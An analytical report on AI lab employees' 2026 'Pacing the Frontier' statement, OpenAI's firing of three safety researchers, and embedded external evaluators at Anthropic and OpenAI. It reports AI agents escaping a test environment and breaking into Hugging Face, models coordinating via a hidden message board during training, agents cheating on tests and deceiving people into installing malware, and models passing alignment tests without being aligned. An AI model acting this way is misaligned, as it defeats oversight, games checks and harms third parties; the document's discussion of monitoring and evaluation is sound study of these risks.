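Reports give different figures because the total changed daily. A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list saved on 28 July has 1,134 signers, of whom 867 (76%) gave a name and 267 (24%) did not. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the next day, and Le360 reported 1,273 on 30 July. SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* reported more than 1,300 by early August, from nearly a dozen companies. The website at one point gave 1,171, which falls between the first two counts. Most people who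 ever signed had therefore done so by the end of the first day, presumably because the organisers gathered names privately before they published.

Anthropic supplied 47% of the signers in the saved copy, though it is much smaller than Google or Meta. The AI researcher Andrew Trask tried to allow for size by dividing each company's signers by the number of staff it had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers in the saved copy | Trask's count, 28 July | Staff on LinkedIn | Signing rate |
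|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google (AI staff) | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | — | — | — |

LinkedIn is an unreliable source for staff numbers because some people never join it, some forget to update it when they leave, and contractors may list a company that does not employ them. Trask's figure of 10,219 for Google can only cover a small part of its workforce, presumably the AI staff, but his 199 signers include anyone who gave Google as an employer, such as the security officer at Google Cloud. The true rate among Google's AI researchers could therefore be lower than 1.9%. Trask also counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which counts "Google DeepMind, Google" twice.

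These errors probably don't change the order. If Anthropic had 20% more staff than LinkedIn showed and OpenAI had 20% fewer, their signing rates would be about 8.2% and 4.2%, so Anthropic's would still be nearly double. The rates don't measure support, since some employees who agree with a letter may never get round to signing it, and others who would agree may never hear of it.

Even at Anthropic, only one in ten employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the first evening. Almost all of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter calling for Altman's return, but they were under pressures that the 2026 signers did not face. Each signature on the 2026 statement is therefore probably better evidence of what the signer believed.

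### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", that asked much more of their employers than the July statement did. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic had refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The letter called on the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse as well.

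The writers believed that the Pentagon was telling each company that the other would give in. They wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand," as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). A public list would show employees and executives at each company how many people at the other agreed with them. Schulman gave a similar reason for signing in July, writing that the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed.

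The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or advocacy group. They checked that everyone who signed was a current employee, and promised to delete the data of those who signed anonymously. Deletion protects those signers from the kind of subpoena Encode received, because the organisers would have no data to hand over, but it also prevents anyone from rechecking the anonymous signatures later.

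According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, the letter had over 450 signatures early on, almost 400 of them from Google employees. About half the signers gave their names. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter had nearly 900 signatures by March. By then, employees of rival companies had filed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic in its legal fight over the military use of its models. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy.

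Half of the early signers in February hid their names, compared with a quarter in July. The most likely reason is that the February signers were telling their own bosses to turn down a powerful customer, whereas in July some of the bosses signed too. Google had far more signers than OpenAI in February but fewer in July. This makes sense because Google's staff had protested against military work before, over Project Maven, and OpenAI's leaders openly backed the July statement.

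Executives could not easily dismiss the February letter as the work of outside campaigners, because its organisers kept their distance from advocacy groups. When a group seeks credit from its donors for helping with such a letter, it makes the letter easier to dismiss. That may be one reason accounts of Encode's and Guidelight's role in July are so vague, though there is no direct evidence for this.

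### Did the wording play down the danger?

Soares went through *Pacing the Frontier* clause by clause and found it "decent by the standards of 2024". His main complaint was that it lacked candour. The statement opens by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares said that experts were arguing over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation was between 2% and 20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed that way about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would be impressed by a joint statement that the bridge might improve commutes.

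He also thought the phrase "address emerging risks" could be read in two ways. An ordinary reader would think of the recent security failures, while a signer could privately take it to mean machines that copy themselves, build their own factories and crush humanity. He saw little use in "security measures" against an AI that was rapidly improving itself. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control."

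Mowshowitz mostly agreed. He too was sad that the opening was so mild, and he preferred Soares's sentence. But he thought many people would not have signed if the statement had used the word "stop", and that it was deliberately and rightly ambiguous about emerging risks. He argued that security measures are necessary even if they may not be sufficient, and that a government that accepts the need for them can learn later that it needs more. The two also disagreed about the phrase that introduces the request by referring to work already under way to monitor new models. Soares read it as an attempt by the labs to look as if they had things under control, while Mowshowitz read it as a pitch to the White House, which would find it easier to extend an existing policy than to adopt a new one.

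If a joint letter is meant to tell the public what insiders believe, Soares is right that this one leaves out the most important part, since a reader could finish it without realising that some signers fear human extinction. But a blunter text would have lost the people whose agreement was most surprising, so Mowshowitz is right if the aim is to show that people who disagree about the danger still want the same preparations. The organisers eased the problem by publishing personal comments next to the statement, which let Gao write about a "deadly race" without committing anyone else to the phrase. However, few signers wrote comments, and few journalists quoted them as prominently as the statement.

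### Dissent or company policy?

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement on the day it appeared. Anthropic pointed out that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. On 4 June, almost eight weeks earlier, the company had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, so its employees were asking for something close to what it already wanted. OpenAI wrote that AI progress might one day be so fast that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement".

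A reader of Mowshowitz's blog saw this as a weakness, arguing that employee letters work when they pressure management, as the letter for Altman's return had done. *Pacing the Frontier* was trying to change US policy, and the reader compared it to the letters against nuclear weapons signed by physicists, who had little influence on the politics even though they had built the bomb. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied in effect that such letters are very useful, because officials don't know what is important and a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

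The first reader is right that this was not much of a rebellion. The employees made no demand that their companies could refuse, and they threatened nothing. Companies could also endorse the statement without having to do anything until governments had acted. A company that fears falling behind if it slows down alone may even prefer a rule that binds its competitors. OpenAI had meanwhile joined Google, Meta and Microsoft on 24 July in signing a letter from Nvidia's chief executive supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Such models are especially hard to pace because nobody can recall them. Stan noted the letter's awkward timing.

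Trask's rates also fit this account. They are highest at Anthropic, where the chief executive signed, and lower at OpenAI, which endorsed the statement. They are lowest at Google, where the most senior signer on the website's opening list was DeepMind's chief strategy officer. But Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI risk, so its higher rate could be due to their views, the chief executive's influence, or both.

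The endorsements were still of some use to employees. OpenAI's July endorsement, like its June post on political spending, gave staff a public position to hold the company to. An OpenAI researcher who thinks progress has become too fast can now quote the company's own view that this might happen and ask how the company would know if it had.

### From an option to a slowdown

Over the next four months other people took up the idea of pacing, and most of them asked for more than the employees had.

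On 3 September, five state legislators who had led the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois called on the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for the federal government (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The labs would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties would be able to verify it. The legislators cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They wrote of pacing "the frontier of AI development", but did not mention the employees' statement.

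Amodei went further nine days later. In July he had signed a request for the option to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must actually slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, he also warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all responded favourably that day.

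Some critics did not want the companies to be in charge of slowing AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This objection applies less to the employees' statement because it asked for government involvement from the start.

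In October, Altman took OpenAI employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. On 30 November, he and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the first names on the July list, suggested measuring a model by how well it predicts text. The signers had in mind technical tools of this sort, but they had wanted governments to help develop them.

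Amodei published a second essay the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for legislation. The table of contents of *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, including outside testing, pacing, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Axios reported in August that Altman had talked with the White House about building tools to pace AI, and that he wanted the government, not any one company, to make the decision. In September, President Trump rejected the calls for AI regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy", but he also said he was forming an AI task force.

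### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers. They say that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly through the public exchange of 12 September, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite the employees' July statement as an early stage of the alleged coordination. The employees had cited "intense competitive pressure" as a reason for governments to step in, but the plaintiffs use that passage as evidence that competitors were looking for a way to stop competing.

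The statement looks like weak evidence of an illegal deal. The signers asked a government to act, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even an antitrust exemption. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, US courts generally do not treat a joint petition to the government as an antitrust violation, though a judge may allow it as background evidence. The signers also made no promise about their employers' conduct.

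Some of the personal comments come closer to what the plaintiffs object to, which is rivals agreeing on restraint among themselves. Schulman, for example, wrote that he would like labs to "start designing these mechanisms voluntarily", before the government got involved. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote as he signed that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust issues. The state legislators' request was riskier still. They urged the labs to negotiate a joint framework, and 15 days later the plaintiffs sued over one.

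Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let labs discuss safety. Altman replied that the work did not have to wait for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

The suit creates a new risk for anyone who organises letters across companies. Lawyers trying to show that rivals coordinated will want to know who drafted the July text, which executives commented on it and what they told each other. An outside group that carried drafts between labs could receive a subpoena, as Encode did in Musk's case. An organiser can reduce the risk by addressing the letter to a government and keeping company plans out of the discussion.

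### What the statement can take credit for

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The employees published their statement a week later, and Nolan linked the two events. Probably the organisers had already started work before the disclosure and the break-in made people more willing to sign. Seven days is little time to draft a text acceptable to people at several rival companies and collect over a thousand names. The statement also does not mention the break-in. It is about automated AI research, as was Anthropic's call in June for a pause mechanism.

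The break-in makes it even harder to credit the statement with what happened afterwards. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He then said on a podcast that the world might have to pace AI development. He had enough reason to change his mind without the statement. The news got worse in August. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* described how OpenAI had trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board, which the company discovered only after the break-in. The state legislators cited the agents' behaviour as their reason for acting. The Anthropic researcher resigned only days before Amodei's September essay, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

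The statement's influence on wording is easier to trace. After July, legislators and two rival chief executives spoke of pacing the frontier, whereas campaigners had previously argued about pauses. The statement was not the only source of this language, because Anthropic had been writing about tools to pace AI in June.

The statement probably also changed what people believed about each other. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped organise *A Right to Warn*, publicly revised his AI forecasts largely because of the day's news, and became more hopeful. Mowshowitz had not expected such a letter to get this much support. If well-informed outsiders were surprised, some executives may have been too. An executive who wants to propose a slowdown has to worry that competitors will refuse and that the company's own researchers will leave for a faster lab. After 28 July, Amodei and Altman each had a list of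 several hundred people at the other's company who wanted the option of a slowdown. That would have made September's exchange less risky, although neither has said so.

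## OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers and the move to formal access

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak's and Balesni's jobs involved a lot of contact with outside safety organisations, and both say OpenAI gave that contact as the reason. Within seven weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI had each announced terms for independent evaluators to work inside the company.

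OpenAI had promised something like this before the firings. On 12 September, Sam Altman called giving evaluators "employee-like access" "a great idea". On 29 September, Greg Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The firings came two days later, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by AIWI's Karl Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (Koch, 2026). All three support AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, but the dates are not in dispute.

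### Two accounts of the firings

OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly which policies it meant, what the information was or who had received it. Tech Times UK's early report, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), said some of the material might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

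On 8 October the researchers published a letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight and advisory bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a separate answer for each of them.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), he wrote on X that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He said that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that nobody at OpenAI had run an investigation like this before, that the company was still working out its policies, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

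Balesni was working on a commitment between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning readable by people. By his account, OpenAI told him it had lost trust in him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The letter says he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

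Wang's answer, which doesn't involve outsiders, is that an executive had given her access to an email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing in her inbox alongside her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and, the letter says, told the executive within minutes.

The three also denied leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their work. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

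The main disagreement is whether there were clear rules to break. OpenAI says there were, but according to the letter, people were still writing them, at least for the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI could do a lot to settle this by publishing the rule it applied to Korbak. It may have decent reasons not to, since employers seldom discuss dismissals and describing the information might reveal some of it.

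The letter also leaves gaps. It confirms that Balesni shared materials with outsiders, but readers can't judge whether what remained after his edits was still sensitive. The researchers write that they do not "believe" they went beyond their mandates, but they and OpenAI could sincerely disagree about this. Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI reportedly fired people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators, which fits Korbak's account and perhaps Balesni's, but not Wang's.

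### Permission that nobody had written down

All three had long-standing ties outside OpenAI. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research in 2023 and worked there on how AI systems come to pursue goals their developers did not intend. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, before returning to OpenAI in 2025. Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Before joining OpenAI, they had started a joint position paper with researchers from across the industry on "chain-of-thought monitorability", the extent to which people can catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Two of them were its lead authors.

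These ties were probably part of why they were useful to OpenAI. No company can prevent a race towards unreadable models by itself, because a competitor may gain an advantage by building one. Somebody has to talk to the competitors and to the evaluators who could check on them, and a founding member of Apollo would know whom to call and would get an honest answer. But people who have worked together for years may not notice when a conversation moves from general research to a company secret.

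The letter repeatedly appeals to norms. It says Korbak upheld the norms that had governed OpenAI's work with third parties since its early days, and that Balesni understood senior people to support what he was doing. It cites no written permission for either of them. Such an understanding protects an employee only while the managers who share it remain in charge and don't change their minds.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in 2024, said that one of the complaints against him concerned conversations with a think tank and a message to a friend, in which he had argued that artificial general intelligence would probably become a government project. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relays his claim that such conversations were normal at OpenAI and that several dozen former colleagues agreed. OpenAI also accused Aschenbrenner of leaking, which he disputed. His account is only one side's,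 though Mowshowitz had seen nobody deny it.

OpenAI's written policy on raising concerns says the company does not tolerate retaliation against people who raise them in good faith. In its background note, OpenAI says employees have a right to report to government agencies. But METR is not a government agency, and Korbak was not reporting misconduct when he answered its questions. A whistleblower policy does little to help someone whose ordinary work is talking to outsiders. The letter therefore asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

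### Did the firings frighten other employees?

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal had made their former coworkers afraid to do things that had been normal there, such as disagreeing openly and consulting outside experts. They argued that if people could be fired in October for conduct that was normal in September, everyone at OpenAI had to guess what was allowed.

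This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. A researcher who hears only that colleagues mishandled sensitive information can't tell whether they did something flagrant or something the researcher had also done. The cautious response is to stop talking to METR, even about things OpenAI would willingly share. OpenAI presumably wanted its staff to be more careful with secrets after the leak to The Information. A clearer explanation of the firings would have discouraged leaks with less damage to the safety work.

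There is little evidence that colleagues fell silent. The letter names nobody who has stopped raising concerns, and the people who wrote it had already left, so they were relying on what others had told them or on assumption. Employees who stayed would know better, but any who are frightened have little reason to say so publicly. Before October, OpenAI's staff had been unusually outspoken. Joshua Achiam had criticised the subpoenas under his own name, and employees had pressed Chris Lehane about the company's politics. A lasting drop in such criticism would support the letter's claim, but it would take more than a few weeks to show.

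The evidence about OpenAI's dealings with outside organisations is better. The three feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give evaluators much narrower access. OpenAI did not end the work. It named METR as one of its embedded assessors in November, so the relationship survived the loss of the employee who had managed much of it. The fear about narrower access proved more accurate.

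### METR's access at Anthropic

Until recently, evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argued that tests at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst failures may also occur while a company uses a model internally, and some depend on company procedures that an outsider with access only to the model cannot see. Apollo concluded that meaningful testing requires evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees.

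Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to this in his essay of 12 September, whatever other labs did. On 15 October, the company announced that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. An evaluator could instead see the evidence and tell the public what it implied.

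Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. The METR team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot block them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, provided it does not reveal what was removed.

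These terms would have solved much of Korbak's problem. An Anthropic researcher who answers a question from the METR team is doing what the company has publicly asked staff to do, and can point to the announcement if a manager later objects. The company could still dismiss the researcher, but it would have a much harder time claiming that the conversation itself was a breach.

METR had already assessed Anthropic under weaker terms. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated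 AI research.

That disagreement counts against the harshest criticism of the arrangement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered with a flat no, arguing that METR was too small, too close to Anthropic and without any authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares the Constellation workspace with lab employees. Gyges argued that a financial auditor with such ties would have to step aside. The November review shows that METR can still disagree with Anthropic in public, though in that case the two agreed about the overall danger. Nobody yet knows how METR would handle a finding that might stop a product launch.

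### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It had supported outside testing of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4, but these "embedded assessors" would see much more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described them as looking at alignment and at safeguards during training and internal use.

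Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.

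Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire is still an odd choice of watchdog because OpenAI might still want to buy it.

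Apollo and Transluce have published enough of their terms to allow a comparison with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Scope | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | Selected models, training data, records and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
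| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others | No terms published |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Delay | None reported | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI can request one |
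| Publication | No veto | Two reports; extra conditions on what staff say | Own report, but nothing on internal-only models |

Under its extra conditions, Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule stops an evaluator from publishing rumors as fact, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether the public hears about something when the only evidence is what an employee saw.

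Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but can publish results only about released ones. If Apollo is right that the worst problems can arise long before release, this restriction keeps some of the most important evidence out of the public report. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, on which Paul Christiano sits. Transluce can also raise disputes about access with the committee, and will report which of its requests for access OpenAI declined. It accepts no payment for the pilot apart from computing, equipment and workspace.

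Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought conversations with employees were valuable because "they tell you what you're missing."

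OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not pre-approved, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to follow Transluce's pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to, but he thought the terms fell well short of Altman's September pledge. He pointed out that OpenAI had presented the terms as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asks for less, and had not mentioned the pledge. The terms do fall short of the pledge, but the firings may not have caused this, since lawyers and security staff might have narrowed Altman's promise anyway.

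### How long the access lasts

Written agreements are supposed to make access last longer than one person's goodwill, but so far these vary in how well they do this. Apollo's and Transluce's agreements expire within months, and OpenAI can end their access by not renewing. METR's access at Anthropic has no announced end date. It is unclear what the agreements say about ending them early, but evaluators who use a company's laptops in its building would find it hard to continue once the company wanted them to leave.

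Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators station at large banks. METR does similar daily work but lacks their authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator and Anthropic could dismiss METR. METR's main protection is that Anthropic would look terrible if it did so after a critical report. President Trump called the White House Accord "morally binding", but no court will enforce it. A law like the Illinois audit requirement gives companies less choice.

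More access will not solve every problem either. Cotra (2026) worried in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing and verification was premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A company may report good results on an alignment test when its training has only taught the model to pass. While the science is this immature, other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it, so each redaction does more harm than it would in accounting. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

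### What an advocacy group could ask for

None of the four assessors is an advocacy group like Encode. Evaluators try to produce findings that people on both sides will believe, and a finding is less useful if readers think the evaluator would have reached it whatever the evidence. An advocacy group works toward a goal it has already chosen, such as an audit law.

METR's November reports show how the two can complement each other. According to NPR, an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research alarmed people in the field, and some of them called for new regulation. NPR's article links to posts by New York legislator Alex Bores and Nathan Calvin of Encode. METR supplied the evidence, and Calvin could argue from it without needing anyone at Anthropic to give him confidential information.

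Advocacy groups could not realistically get the kind of access METR has at Anthropic. Anthropic requires evaluators to have technical expertise, and OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest and security risks. A lobbyist campaigning for a law the company opposes would struggle to meet these requirements, and the company would reasonably fear that its secrets might come up in a hearing. Advocacy groups also should not want this kind of access, because evaluators accept limits on what they publish in return. A group that let a lab remove passages from its reports would be giving up its freedom to criticise and would be much closer to being captured by the lab.

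Some of the more mundane terms of formal access agreements would suit an advocacy group. It could ask a lab to state in writing which employees may talk to it and about what, to name a contact, to confirm or deny particular claims on the record, and to provide a route to the board's safety committee when the contact stops answering. None of this involves confidential information. Both sides could publish the arrangement, and the group could say when the lab had refused a request, as Transluce plans to. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal. A group with no access to models needs that right just as much, because otherwise its supporters may assume that friendly meetings with a lab give it influence.

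Advocacy groups can also press for better terms on evaluators' behalf, because an evaluator may hesitate to complain about a lab that could decline to renew its agreement. Encode has no such agreement to lose, so it could regularly remind OpenAI of Altman's September pledge.

### What outsiders owe an employee

A careless conversation may briefly embarrass an advocate, but it could end an employee's career. Advocates also tend to have more experience with such conversations. They should therefore take most of the responsibility for anticipating what could go wrong, and start before the employee has said anything sensitive.

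Asking whether a manager knows about the conversation is a sensible start, but Balesni's case suggests it is not enough. By his account, he kept his managers informed, worked with executives and board members, and still lost his job. The advocacy group should also ask who approved the contact and whether the employee could prove that approval a year later. If the employee answers that everybody does this, the conversation should keep to published facts and the employee's own opinions. The group should also refuse documents, even carefully edited ones, because the employee and the company may disagree about what is sensitive.

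NPR reports that under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not pre-approved approaches its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who sees Apollo's team in the building and assumes it is safe to raise a concern with them could unintentionally alert the company. It isn't clear whether the assessors would have to name the employee. Apollo should explain the rule wherever employees might look up how to contact it, so that they read it before they write. Someone who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing who they are needs an anonymous channel or a lawyer.

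A court could order an outside group to release its notes of a conversation with an employee, but those notes can also protect the employee. METR's record of its exchanges with Korbak, for instance, might be the best independent evidence of what he passed on. There is a risk whether or not the group keeps notes, and the employee should know which risk they are accepting.

If an employee is fired, their interests may diverge from the advocacy group's. Korbak and colleagues said they had not told the media about their dismissal and would much rather have avoided publicity. They wrote affectionately about OpenAI and asked it to continue its work with outsiders. Four days after the researchers published their letter, Koch and his co-authors cited the case in Fortune as evidence that companies cannot police themselves. This was fair comment, since the letter was already public, and the argument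 has merit. But an advocate gains from making a dismissal look as scandalous as possible, while a dismissed researcher may want to work at a lab again. A group that had been in touch with the employee should ask before telling the story, and offer help with a lawyer whether or not the employee agrees.

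## Groups that campaign against a lab while seeking its employees' support

After OpenAI's subpoena, Encode softened its public tone so that the two organisations could keep talking. Other advocacy groups would rather not depend on a lab's goodwill. They protest outside its offices, publish accusations and pressure it over its decisions. Some also hope to win over its staff, which is awkward because the lab pays those people and may employ many of their friends.

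### PauseAI outside the offices

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. It is a network of local groups that wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems. It has mainly held small protests outside AI companies' offices, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. PauseAI doesn't appear to ask employees for any particular action, so a sympathetic researcher who walks past a protest may not know what to do next.

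In March 2026, Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's US branch, spoke at a protest called Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. It took place on a Saturday, when most of the staff were presumably at home. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at a few dozen to a couple of hundred. Protests like this one made cautious demands, such as that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else does. Four months later, more than 500 Anthropic employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for something milder but related, though it had no connection to the protest apart from the subject.

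Some PauseAI volunteers consider how lab employees will see their campaigns. One, who had given up a career in machine learning to join, described a campaign about specific voluntary testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken. The campaigners had considered how DeepMind's staff would feel about it. This seems a better way to reach employees than a general demand to stop, because an employee can check whether the company broke a promise and ask a manager about it. There is little public evidence of how DeepMind's staff responded.

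Companies have responded to this kind of activism most clearly by tightening security. In November 2025, OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices after threats from a person linked to Stop AI, a more radical group whose members had blocked the company's doors. PauseAI says Stop AI's founders started their own group because PauseAI would not let them break the law. But in 2024 PauseAI organised a protest with the person who Stop AI later said had made the threats. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server.

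PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally", and nobody has shown that the group encouraged either incident. But an employee whose office is locked down can't be expected to know which activists follow the law. PauseAI probably lost some chances to talk to staff because of people it did not control.

### Meetings first, protests later

The Midas Project, which Tyler Johnston founded, behaves more like a watchdog. It campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring and supported AIWI's push for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies. Both demands were addressed to companies. It isn't clear that The Midas Project asks employees for anything or has a regular way of reaching them, though employees gain when their company publishes such a policy. OpenAI responded to the restructuring campaign with a subpoena, but it later met much of the demand on whistleblowing policies, which would have been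 a small concession.

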